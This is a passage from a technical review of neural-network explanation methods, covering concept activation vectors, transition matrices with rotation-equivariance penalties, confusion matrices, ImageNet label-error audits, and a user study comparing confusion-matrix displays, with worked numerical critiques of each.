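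In *$\alpha$-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. They also question the usual remedy of splitting the examples into groups, computing a CAV from each and averaging the scores. Each CAV is then noisier because it is trained on fewer examples. Under a Gaussian model, a single CAV trained on all the examples gives the same average score as this method for one choice of α, with no larger variance.

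T's estimates are continuous, so they have no such jump, but the rules that experts apply to them have one. Under the cardiologists' rule for the heart scans, an estimated ejection fraction of 44.9% is a sign of disease and 45.1% is not. *SEMTRA* places its thresholds where few samples lie, which makes such flips rarer. A display could also show the uncertainty. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) propose a Bayesian method for estimating it and report that the method needs few labels and depends less on choices made during training.

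### Switching to another dataset

The bootstrap can't show what would happen with data from another source. Suppose a concept equals the square of a hidden feature. If the fitted samples have feature values of 1 and 2, the least-squares weight is 1.8. If they have values of 3 and 4, the weight is 3.64. Each weight is the best linear fit to its own data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't make the two weights agree.

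*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations change with the data used to compute them. It explained the same network, which assigns photographs to 365 kinds of scene, using two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One method predicts the network's output from the concepts present in an image. For the class "hockey arena", it selected grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A second method labels individual hidden features with the concept they respond to. Of 123 features, 60 received very different labels from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

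They also compared CAVs for 32 concepts, using one vector from ADE20k and one from Pascal for each concept. The vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets explain this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

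The labels and the selected concepts are strong evidence that explanations depend on the dataset. The cosine similarities are weaker evidence, because two vectors can point in different directions and still give similar estimates. In the earlier example of two nearly equal hidden features, the weights (1, 0) and (−4, 5) have a cosine of −0.62, but their estimates for the two samples differ by at most 0.05. A better test would measure how well the vector from ADE20k detects the concept in the images from Pascal.

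*SEMTRA* contains a similar test for T. On animals left out of the fit, T's accuracy averaged 48%, ranging from 94% for bobcats to 0% for bats. The preprint attributes the failure on bats to the network's features, which it says lack the necessary information. The fitting data could equally be the cause, because the dataset contains only mammals and leaving out bats removed all the flying animals. Fitting T again with some bats included would distinguish the two explanations.

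### Rotating the input

Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that the CAV for a concept also depends on the layer and on where in the image the concept appears. An explanation can therefore change even when the user would say the image shows the same thing. Radiuk and colleagues address one such case, image rotation, in *Equivariant Transition Matrices*. A map is equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then transforming the output.

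To build this into T, they describe rotation by its generator, a matrix that gives the rate at which features change when a rotation begins. Let a be an image's row of hidden features and b its row of concept features. After a rotation by a small angle ε, they become approximately

a + εaJ_A and b + εbJ_B

where J_A and J_B are the two generators. Rotating first and then mapping gives aT + εaJ_AT, while mapping first and then rotating gives aT + εaTJ_B. The difference is εa(J_AT − TJ_B). The symmetry defect is the size of J_AT − TJ_B, or how far the two routes disagree. If it is zero, they agree for large angles as well, because a large rotation consists of many small ones. The fit minimises

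‖AT − B‖² + λ‖J_AT − TJ_B‖²

For a concept that shouldn't change under rotation, such as the volume of a ventricle, the matching part of J_B is zero. The penalty then discourages mapping the concept in T to any combination of hidden features that changes when the image is rotated.

Suppose two hidden features and two concept features both describe the horizontal and vertical extent of a pen stroke, and the measurements give a T with 1 and 0.8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. T maps a horizontal stroke (1, 0) to (1, 0), and a quarter turn of that result gives (0, 1). If the image is turned first, the hidden features become (0, 1) and T maps them to (0, 0.8), so the explained stroke shrinks by a fifth just because the image has turned. With one horizontal and one vertical stroke as data and λ = 0.5, the value that Radiuk and colleagues chose, the diagonal entries become 0.933 and 0.867.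 The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.067, but each stroke now has an error of 0.067.

If the 0.8 was a measurement error, this is an improvement. But the network may store vertical extent 1.25 times too large, in which case 0.8 is the right correction. The correct J_A would reflect that scaling, and the symmetry defect would be zero from the start. A wrong J_A would move T away from the right answer, so the method depends on a good estimate of the generator.

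Radiuk and colleagues estimate generators from finite differences, by comparing features before and after a small rotation. With 490 hidden features, J_A has 240,100 entries. J_A may also not exist in any useful sense, since nothing in ordinary training requires a network's features to rotate neatly. Dinh and Deny (2026) instead train a network so that such operators work on its hidden features. They too use simple data, rotated and shifted digits with added noise, and they note that extending the approach to more complex images is difficult.

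A published peer review of *Equivariant Transition Matrices* describes a large reduction in the symmetry defect with comparable reconstruction quality, on fifteen synthetic samples and on MNIST. The reduction is almost guaranteed, because the fit penalises the defect directly. The comparable reconstruction quality is more informative, since it suggests that enforcing consistency reduced accuracy only slightly. A test on images rotated by angles not used to estimate the generators would be stronger evidence.

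The reviewers mainly questioned how far the results extend. The method assumes that hidden features and concept features both rotate approximately linearly, which may fail for concepts that experts define by rules of thumb. For the synthetic samples, the researchers used MDS to place the features on a plane and rotated them there, and one reviewer worried that this distorts the generators. Another reviewer pointed out that the experiments cover only rotations in a plane. The size of the computation is also a concern. For a T as large as the one in the 2024 MNIST experiment, writing out the penalty as an ordinary regression would take a table of about 150 billion numbers, so the researchers suggest an iterative solver that avoids building it.

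To answer the objection that they compare mainly with their own earlier work, the researchers could test against *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, which adds a similar penalty during training. The two reviewers who raised these objections recommended publication after one revision, and one wrote that the researchers had solved all the problems. But the review record is weak evidence of quality, because three of the other reviewer's thirteen comments are about soil, climate or satellite data, which have nothing to do with the paper.

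A small symmetry defect doesn't make an explanation faithful. If every entry of T is zero, the defect is zero for any pair of generators, and the explanation is stable but contains no information. An explanation also shouldn't always stay the same. If a network recognises a tumour in an upright scan but misses it in a tilted one, a faithful explanation must differ between the two scans. A user who turns a six upside down will see the network's answer change to nine, while a perfectly equivariant T returns the same reconstructed digit upside down.

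## What does a confusion matrix reveal about a network, and what does it hide?

When a network classifies an upside-down six as a nine, the confusion matrix adds one to its count of sixes classified as nines. The count shows how often the network makes this mistake, but not that rotation causes it. The matrix also counts a correct answer as an error whenever the label is wrong. On a well-known image collection, wrong labels account for a large share of the best networks' apparent errors.

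### Reading by row and by column

Suppose a network has to tell cats from lynxes, and the test set has 1,000 cats and 50 lynxes:

| | Predicted cat | Predicted lynx |
|---|---|---|
| True cat | 950 | 50 |
| True lynx | 25 | 25 |

By raw count, cats are the bigger problem, with 50 errors against 25. Dividing each row by its total reverses this, because the network misclassifies 5% of the cats and 50% of the lynxes. Dividing each column by its total shows that 50 of the 75 lynx predictions, or two thirds, are actually cats, while only 2.6% of the cat predictions are actually lynxes. Row rates are needed to estimate how many lynxes a wildlife camera will miss, and column rates to judge how likely a lynx alert is to be correct.

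Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neo* that dividing each cell by its row total puts each class's recall on the diagonal, while dividing by the column total puts its precision there. For lynxes, recall is 50% and precision is 33%. Overall accuracy is 92.9%, but always answering "cat" would score 95.2%.

Column rates depend on how common each class is. If the test set had 1,000 lynxes and the row rates stayed the same, the network would correctly identify 500 of them, and only 50 of its 550 lynx predictions, or 9%, would be cats. Precision measured on one test set therefore doesn't carry over to a forest with a different proportion of lynxes. Row rates carry over better, as long as the animals of each class look much the same in both places.

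Normalising also makes small classes look as well measured as large ones. With only 50 lynxes, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% error rate runs from about 36% to 64%, but a display of percentages alone doesn't show this range.

Still, normalising can uncover errors that the counts obscure. Görtler and colleagues at Apple built Neo, an interactive system that displays confusion matrices with a choice of normalisations. They used it on a model that finds buttons, text and other elements in screenshots of mobile apps. The test data had about 42,000 text elements and 18,000 icons, and these two classes dominated the matrix's colours. After normalising, the researchers could see that the model often confused ticked checkboxes with icons.

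### Putting similar classes together

The order of the classes in a confusion matrix has a large effect on what people can see in it, though it doesn't change the numbers. If similar classes are next to each other, confusions between them form square blocks along the diagonal. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) used this ordering to study networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, contained over 98% of the errors. If the errors were random and the blocks equally large, only about half would fall inside them.

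An algorithm that searches for blocks will find some even in random errors. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) checks for this by simulating a classifier with 30 classes that gets 40% of its predictions wrong at random, then ordering its matrix by the same method as the real ones. Alsallakh and colleagues have a different safeguard, because they found the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy without using the networks' errors.

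Frequent confusions outside the blocks often pointed to faults in the dataset. ImageNet has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile, missile", for "sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses", and for an aeroplane and its wing. Such problems affect about 5% of the classes. The researchers found individual labelling mistakes, such as a lion labelled as a monkey, by looking for very confident errors in which the network gave the recorded label a very low probability.

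In AlexNet, an early image network, the main blocks were visible after a single pass through the training images, so the network had learned to tell natural objects from artefacts long before it could separate individual classes. The researchers then added branches that trained the early layers to recognise broad groups, and the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%.

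The paper attributes the whole improvement to the class hierarchy. But the branches also give the early layers a more direct training signal, which could help even if the classes were grouped arbitrarily. The paper doesn't report a version with arbitrary groups, which would separate the two effects.

### Labels with several levels or parts

Neo lets the user merge classes into larger groups. If lemons and oranges become "citrus", Neo counts a lemon that the model calls an orange as correct and recalculates the scores. Görtler and colleagues opened the groups one at a time for an ImageNet network. The network's accuracy for shores was 88%, against 91% to 99% for most other landscapes. The network confused lakesides and seasides with each other and with sandbars and promontories, which belong to a different branch of the hierarchy. The hierarchy is built from word meanings, so it can separate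 classes that look alike.

Some models assign several labels to each item, such as a fruit's type and taste. With three types and three tastes, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of true and predicted labels, too many for a simple table. A user of Neo can restrict the table to items with a particular label, add up the counts over a label that doesn't matter, or nest one label inside another.

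The researchers tried this on a simple classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia. Of about 5,000 mildly toxic comments in the test data, it found about 2,000, or 40%. The researchers conclude that the classifier can't distinguish mildly toxic comments from harmless ones, and that the next step is probably a different architecture. The confusion matrix doesn't support either conclusion, because it shows the result for only one threshold. A lower threshold for calling a comment toxic would catch more of the mildly toxic ones, but it would also raise more false alarms.

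### Following errors through training and through the layers

An ordinary confusion matrix describes a network at one point in training. In *ConfusionFlow*, Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019) replaced each cell with a small chart of its value over training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared its errors on the original test images with those on a newer set, CIFAR-10.1. Throughout training, the network confused cars with trucks about twice as often on the new images. It confused most other pairs of classes at similar rates on both sets.

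An engineer can use this finding to decide which images to inspect, but it is less reliable than a steady curve makes it seem. The network is tested on the same images after every round of training, so a few unusual trucks could raise the whole curve. The new test set is also considerably smaller, so each unusual image counts for more.

In *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, Halnaut, Giot and colleagues instead follow classes through the layers. For each layer, they group the images that the layer processes similarly. They draw coloured bands between the groups of successive layers, so a class that the network recognises early soon gets its own band. In LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, some digits separated in the early layers, and similar-looking ones only later. In VGG16, a larger network, the first layers separated most digits, and the next ones made little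 progress until near the end. Halnaut and colleagues suggest that some of the layers in between do little for this task, which is plausible because those layers had been trained on ImageNet photographs, not digits.

However, the groups depend on relevance scores, which the researchers compute backwards from the network's output, so a class may appear to separate in an early layer partly because of what later layers do with its features. The groups in VGG16's last layer also mix classes that the network predicts correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that their clustering method may be at fault. Removing the supposedly idle layers and retraining the rest would test more directly whether the network needs them.

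*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* places a confusion matrix next to a map of the hidden states of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates its hidden features after each word. The confusion matrix counts each misclassified text as one error, but the tool's heat maps of the support for each class show how the errors differ. For one Reuters news text, the support was spread almost evenly over five classes. For another, the network confidently predicted "acquisition" when the correct class was "earns".

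These displays are mainly for exploring. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 works and calls for more systems that let users confirm a suspicion by changing the input or the network's internals and observing the result.

### From confusions to hidden features

Classes that a network often confuses tend to have similar hidden features. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and made a confusion matrix for each classifier. Features from early layers could separate broad groups of classes almost as well as the network's output, but only features from deeper layers could separate similar classes.

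How often a network confuses two classes depends on how much they overlap and where the last layer draws the boundary, not just on how close they are. Suppose a network has one hidden feature, which averages 1.0 for cats and 1.2 for lynxes, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For lions and tigers it averages 5 and 8, with a standard deviation of 2. If the boundary between each pair lies halfway, the network will almost never confuse cats with lynxes, although they are much closer together than lions and tigers. It will misclassify about 23% of lions and tigers if the values follow a bell curve.

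Nor does a confusion matrix determine what a network relies on. Suppose that a test set has 100 cats and 100 lynxes. Typical cats have plain ears and sit indoors, and typical lynxes have tufted ears and stand in snow. An atypical image has the ears or the background of the other class. Each class contains the same mix:

| Images per class | Typical background | Atypical background |
|---|---|---|
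| Typical ears | 64 | 16 |
| Atypical ears | 16 | 4 |

One network classifies images using only the ears, and another uses only the background. Their confusion matrices are identical, with 80 correct predictions and 20 errors in each row. But only four of the misclassified images in each class are the same for both networks, and the other 16 are different. Training on more cats in snow could help the network that uses the background but would not help the one that uses the ears.

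An analyst could tell these networks apart by comparing the lists of images they misclassify. But if every animal with tufted ears in the test set stood in snow and every other animal sat indoors, even the lists would match. The analyst would then have to change the backgrounds and see which network's predictions changed. A transition matrix alone couldn't show whether a network uses the ears or the background.

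Real networks can also make similar kinds of errors on different images. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined two leading networks, ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The mix of error types didn't differ significantly between them, yet ViT-3B correctly classified about half of the images behind Greedy Soups' 341 apparent errors. ViT-3B also misclassified the other half, which is far more overlap than the six or so images expected if the networks made errors independently at these rates.

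### Several causes in one cell

A cell can also combine groups with very different error rates. In the first example, the network classified 50 of 1,000 cats as lynxes. Suppose 100 of the cats are Maine Coons, a large breed that often has tufted ears, and the network misclassified 45 of them as lynxes. The error rate is then 45% for Maine Coons and 0.6% for all other cats, but the table shows only the overall rate of 5%.

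Neo can produce a separate table for each breed if the dataset records it. Otherwise, the hidden features may help find groups of similar images. Alsallakh and colleagues compared the features of all the mushroom images and found distinct groups, such as red mushrooms. An analyst still has to look at the images to see what each group has in common.

As networks improve, their errors also become too sparse for the table to reveal much. A table for 1,000 classes has 999,000 cells off the diagonal. ViT-3B's 378 confirmed errors produced 481 confused pairs of classes, because some images have several correct labels. Most pairs occurred only once or twice, and the most frequent, such as American chameleon and green lizard, occurred five times. Vasudevan and colleagues found no consistent pattern among the confused pairs. At that level of accuracy, reading the errors one at a time is practical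 and probably more useful than studying the table.

An ordinary confusion matrix also allows only one correct label per image. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of an ox in front of a barn and a fence. ImageNet has classes for all three, but the label is "ox", so the prediction "barn" counts as an error. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class. Other classes overlap by definition. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so an African elephant with tusks belongs to both classes.

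The single label assigned to an image can be arbitrary, as with images that appear in both the training and validation sets. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, had exact duplicates in the training set, each with a different label. For the duplicates they could check, about two thirds of the training labels were also acceptable.

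Language models that answer in free text add another source of error. Someone has to sort the answers into classes before counting them, and any sorting mistakes end up in the matrix.

### What audits of ImageNet have found

Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five reviewers examine all 676 of ViT-3B's apparent errors to find out how many were real. The scoring already accepted extra labels that earlier reviewers had added to some images. The panel still found that in 298 cases (44%), the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was faulty. In one case, the network had predicted "bagel" for an image of unbaked bagels labeled "dough". After this review, the network's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

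A review of this kind can only raise a network's score, because the panel didn't check images where the network's prediction matched the label, and some of those labels must be wrong too. The reviewers also wrote the paper and, by their own account, weren't experts on dog breeds or animal species. They still judged about 40% of the remaining 378 errors to be major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong.

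Peychev and colleagues automated the review and applied it to 962 models. Missing labels for other objects in the image explained up to 60% of a model's errors under the usual single-label scoring. After accounting for these and for overlapping classes, they sorted the remaining errors by type. For ViT-3B, one can compare the results with the panel's:

| Type of error | Panel's count | Same type in the automated review |
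|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 242 | 192 |
| Object has no ImageNet class, and the network chose a similar one | 54 | 20 |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 |

The automated review left 62 of the 378 errors unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest, though that percentage depends heavily on the first row. In a spurious correlation, the network predicts an object that is absent from the image because the object's usual surroundings are present, such as skis in a photograph of a ski mask and mountains. The two reviews agreed on only seven of these errors, so the finding that spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the best models' errors on artefacts is uncertain.

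The automated review detects such errors by checking whether the predicted class often appears with one of the correct classes in other photographs. Like a confusion matrix, it uses labels and predictions, not the network's hidden features. Finding that skis and ski masks often appear together makes it plausible that the network relied on the surroundings, but one would have to change the surroundings to confirm this.

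Later work suggests that adding missing labels isn't enough. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes and found that no ImageNet label was correct for about 5% of them. A network is marked correct on such an image only if it predicts the original, wrong label.

Even a low rate of wrong labels can distort the figures for a rare class. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the 1,000 cats as lynxes. The test set then has 70 supposed lynxes, 20 of which are cats. A perfect network would classify those 20 as cats, so it would appear to misclassify 29% of the lynxes.

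Relabelling can also preserve the errors it is meant to remove. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), one earlier project accepted the original label whenever six selected networks all agreed with it. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake the networks share with the original annotators stays in the data.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new effort to relabel the whole validation set. It reports that label errors make model rankings unstable and carry over into other test sets derived from ImageNet. An engineer who checks a suspicious cell against one of those sets may therefore find the same faulty labels.

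## How do interactive tools link hidden features to concepts, and do they help people?

In the transition-matrix method, an analyst compares a map of the hidden features with a map of the concept features, and can also draw a boundary between classes by hand. Neither step is as informative as it looks. Other tools show rules or pairs of networks in interactive matrices. A controlled experiment on confusion matrices found that plain labels help readers a great deal, but neither of the 2024 papers on transition matrices tests whether T helps its users.

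### Comparing two maps

*Explainable Deep Learning* doesn't define how similar the two maps must be before the analyst computes T. For its synthetic samples, the text describes the two maps as similar in topology apart from rotation, but the figure caption mentions "notable differences" in where the points lie and how they overlap.

Flattening many dimensions into two also changes the distances. If four classes are all one unit apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, no drawing on a plane can keep all six distances equal. The closest MDS can get is a square with sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21, so two pairs of classes look 41% further apart than the other four. A reader could easily conclude that the network separates those two pairs better. Ten equally distant classes would need nine dimensions. PCA, by contrast, puts two groups on top of each other if they differ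 only in a direction the map leaves out.

The paper shows maps only for the synthetic samples and the Iris flowers, which both have three classes. These are the easiest cases because three class centres always fit on a plane without distortion. The check can also hardly fail here, since any two sets of features that separate three classes will each produce a map with three groups in a triangle.

Even two identical maps wouldn't establish a linear relation. If the analyst shuffles the rows of B within each class, each image of a 4 gets the slant of another 4. The map of B stays the same because it contains the same points, but T can now estimate little more than the average slant of each class. An interactive display could reveal this problem by highlighting a selected sample in both maps.

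The check can also reject a good mapping. For example, a network might have four hidden features, the first two varying ten times as much as the last two, and the two concepts might equal the last two features. A PCA map of the hidden features would then show almost only the first two, so it might look nothing like the map of the concepts, even though T recovers both concepts exactly. The maps are more useful for spotting outliers and mislabelled samples.

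### Drawing a boundary by hand

In the Iris experiment, the analyst's drawing affects the result directly. The dataset has 50 flowers from each of three species, setosa, versicolor and virginica, with the length and width of the sepals and petals. *Explainable Deep Learning* uses the following procedure:

1. MDS reduces the four measurements to two coordinates, which place each flower on a map.
2. The analyst draws a straight line that separates setosa from the other species, and takes as many points on it as there are measurements, in this case four.
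3. A transition matrix converts each point into four measurements. Here A holds the map coordinates and B the measurements, so T has two rows and four columns.
4. The researchers look for a hyperplane through the converted points. A hyperplane is the counterpart of a dividing line in more dimensions, and its equation is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ = b.

The last step can't work as intended because the converted points all lie on one straight line. Any point on the drawn line has the form p + sq, where p is a point on the line, q is its direction and s is a number, and T converts it to pT + s(qT). A hyperplane that contains two points of a line contains all of them, so the third and fourth points add no information. Fixing a hyperplane in four dimensions takes four independent conditions, and the drawn line supplies only two, so the hyperplane can still rotate around the line like a door on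 its hinge. With 490 hidden features, 490 points on the line would still supply only two conditions.

The paper first computes the coefficients with a formula based on determinants. When there are more than two features, points on a line make every determinant zero, and therefore every coefficient. Such failures follow from the method itself, though the paper attributes them to the characteristics of the data. When the formula fails, the paper uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the coefficients and keeps those that bring the hyperplane closest to the points. Infinitely many hyperplanes pass through the points exactly, so the algorithm picks one more or less by chance.

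In the paper's synthetic example, that choice determines whether the hyperplane separates any of the classes. The example has fifteen samples with five features, and the five converted points are evenly spaced along a line, as expected. The reported hyperplane passes through all five points and separates class 1 from the other two classes. The hyperplane 0.115x₁ + x₂ = 0.305 passes through the same five points, apart from rounding, and does equally well on the algorithm's criterion, but all fifteen samples lie on one side of it.

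The converted line is also in the wrong place. Its values for the second feature are between 0.05 and 0.30, while those of the samples are between −3.5 and −0.8. One reason is that T has no constant term, so it converts the origin of the map into a sample whose features are all zero.

For the Iris flowers, the reported hyperplane, multiplied by 100,000 for readability, is

0.5 × sepal length + 3 × sepal width − 4.3 × petal length − 1.8 × petal width = 3.1

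The first setosa in the dataset measures 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 centimetres, which gives 6.67 on the left-hand side. The first versicolor gives −9.63. Under the paper's check, setosa flowers should fall above 3.1 and the others below, and the paper lists the results for 15 of the 150 flowers.

Separating setosa from the other species is a very easy test because petal length alone is enough. No setosa petal in the dataset is longer than 1.9 centimetres, and no petal of the other species is shorter than 3. Yet the printed coefficients put one setosa, with measurements of 4.5, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, on the wrong side, with a result of 3.02. Slightly more precise coefficients, inferred from the results in the paper's table, put this flower on the right side by less than 0.01 centimetres. The nearest flower of another species is about 1.4 centimetres from the hyperplane, so a hyperplane with a much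 wider margin was possible. The abstract says that the hyperplane improved classification accuracy, but the paper gives no accuracy before or after. Separating versicolor from virginica would have been a harder test because those species overlap.

The original coefficients are around 0.00001, although the algorithm allows any values from −1 to 1. They are probably this small because the printed criterion allows all the coefficients to be zero, which satisfies the equation for every point. Shrinking the coefficients therefore improves the score on that criterion without moving the hyperplane. Requiring the weight vector to have length one would prevent this.

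A simpler way to turn a drawn line into a boundary is to fit a matrix in the opposite direction, with a constant term, to estimate the map coordinates y₁ and y₂ from the features. If the drawn line is u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = c, substituting the two estimates gives one linear equation in the original features, which defines a hyperplane.

Even a correct version of this step wouldn't explain a network, and the Iris experiment doesn't involve one. In a network such as the one for MNIST, the last layer already defines the boundary between any two classes as the hyperplane where their scores are equal, and an engineer can read it from the weights. A person who draws a line on a map creates a new classifier, which may disagree with the network where the network's decisions are hardest to understand.

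### Displays of concepts and rules

*Explainable Deep Learning* shows users the output of T instead of its entries. For each digit, it shows the original, the reconstruction and the difference between them side by side. For the news article, it shades words in red and sentences in green, with darker shades for more weight. These displays are easy to read, but they leave out the hidden features, so a user can't trace an estimate back to the network.

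Showing the concept estimates for one sample, with a margin of error for each, would probably help people more than showing T as a heat map. The heat map would have a row for each hidden feature, a column for each concept and a colour for each weight. For MNIST, it would have 384,160 cells, and the colours would make it easy to mistake unstable weights for measures of importance.

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a matrix for domain experts, such as doctors, who work with machine learning but know little about it. Each row is an if-then rule and each column is an input feature, so conditions on the same feature line up and are easier to compare than in a list of sentences. To extract the rules, an algorithm estimates the distribution of the input features, draws new samples from it, labels them with the model's predictions, and trains a list of rules on those labels. The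 fidelity of the list is the share of samples for which the rules and the model make the same prediction.

By generating samples, the algorithm gets unlimited training data and can test the model on inputs it hasn't seen. But if the estimated distribution is poor, some rules may describe combinations that don't occur in reality. The lists can also grow to hundreds of rules, so the tool hides those that cover few samples or predict the class with little certainty. This makes the matrix readable but may hide the rare cases in which a model tends to fail.

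The rules form an ordered list, and each applies only if none of the earlier ones does. Suppose the first rule predicts heart disease for an ejection fraction below 45%, and the second predicts a healthy heart for a wall of normal thickness. For a patient with an ejection fraction of 30% and a normal wall, the list predicts disease, but someone who read only the second row would expect a healthy heart. The rows have to be read together, as do the weights in a column of T.

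Ming and colleagues illustrate their rules with an everyday explanation, that it will rain because one's knees hurt. Such a rule can mislead. If the model uses air pressure and knees hurt when the pressure falls, a rule about knees can match the model's forecasts well even though the model has no information about knees. RuleMatrix can't detect this because it treats the model as a black box. It describes the step to the prediction, which T leaves out, but it doesn't link hidden features to anything.

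*A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presents another tool, which compares a network trained on one kind of image with the same network after further training on another kind. One view uses matrices to show how similar the neurons of the old network are to those of the new one. Each neuron's output is a hidden feature. Another view shows how well each neuron distinguishes the two kinds of image.

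In an example with Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, some neurons responded very differently to the two kinds of image. Neuron 173 in layer 5 responded similarly to both, so it may be useful to both networks. The display also showed that the networks differed greatly in accuracy on classes such as filing cabinets and phones. An engineer can use this to decide where to look, but would still have to remove neuron 173 to find out whether the new network depends on it. The neuron also has no concept label, though a transition matrix could suggest one if its estimates were reliable for both kinds of image.

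Ma and colleagues evaluated their tool with two case studies and expert interviews, and the experts who helped define its requirements co-authored the paper. Ming and colleagues used two use cases and a usability study. A case study can show that a skilled user can find something with a tool, but researchers need a comparison group to find out whether people understand a model better with the tool than without it.

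### A controlled test of confusion matrices

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran such a comparison in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*. They first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 others about a standard confusion matrix showing the results of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The main obstacle was terms such as "false positive", which all seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with. One interviewee asked whether "positive" meant that a defendant had a high risk score or had reoffended. About half of the survey participants were also unsure which direction to read the table in.

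In the main experiment, 483 people in the United States each saw one of five displays. The first was the standard matrix. The second was the same matrix with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the plain labels in a bar chart, a tree diagram or a flow chart with arrows from one category to the next. Participants then answered eleven questions. Four asked them to find a number, four to compare numbers or work out percentages, and three to predict how the program would treat a new defendant. They also rated how easy the display was to understand, from 1 to 7. The table gives average scores:

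| Display | Finding (of 4) | Comparing (of 4) | Predicting (of 3) | Total (of 11) | Ease (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels raised the average score from 60% to 74%, and people found the matrix much easier to understand. But the labels had no significant effect on the comparison questions. Some of these require a choice between row and column rates, and a reader can know what each cell means without knowing which total to divide by.

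The flow chart added another 0.73 correct answers compared with the matrix with plain labels. This evidence is weaker, because the standard error is 0.33 and the researchers tested three new displays on several outcomes. The flow chart also did not differ significantly from the bar chart. Although participants answered more questions correctly with the flow chart than with the matrix, they did not find it easier to understand, and their average rating was slightly lower. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because people were less familiar with the new design.

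The experiment is limited to one subject area and two classes, and its participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. The researchers excluded 91 of the 574 people who took part, including those who didn't finish. If more people gave up on the standard matrix, those who remained may have been unusually patient, and the true benefit of plain labels could be larger. The questions test whether people can read the results correctly, but not whether they make better decisions.

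Participants who already knew confusion matrices were also excluded, so the findings may not apply to specialists. Beauxis-Aussalet (2019) distinguishes what end users need to know about a classifier's errors from what developers need to know. Its evaluation compared a simplified bar chart with confusion matrices and another standard chart, with participants who had three kinds of expertise. A test of transition matrices would need a similar range of expertise, because a cardiologist and a patient would read the same 20 heart measurements differently.

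Plain labels alone are not enough for T, because a label such as "slant" is only as accurate as the mapping. In a confusion matrix, by contrast, "labeled high risk but did not re-offend" describes exactly what the cell counts. If a column of T mainly detects the class, labeling it "slant" makes the estimate easier to read but the mistake harder to notice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran studies with people and concluded that concept explanations become much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. Barmak and colleagues use fewer heart measurements and ECG signs than that. The news experiment has 1,024 word scores, 32 times as many as the limit, so users can work only with a selection, and the choice of words becomes part of the explanation.

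### Is it enough that users trust the model?

*Explainable Deep Learning* argues that trust is a sufficient criterion because the quality of an explanation is subjective and depends on the user's ability to understand the model's decisions.

An explanation is useless to its intended users if they can't understand it, however accurate it is, and doctors won't use a system they have no reason to trust. But whether users' trust is justified can be checked objectively, by testing whether they trusted the model when it was right.

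Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 cases right. With one explanation, doctors trust and act on all 100 predictions, including the ten errors. With another, they trust and act on only 87, including two errors, and check the other 13, five of which are correct. The second explanation is clearly better for patients even though doctors trust fewer predictions, but under the paper's criterion, the first would be at least as good.

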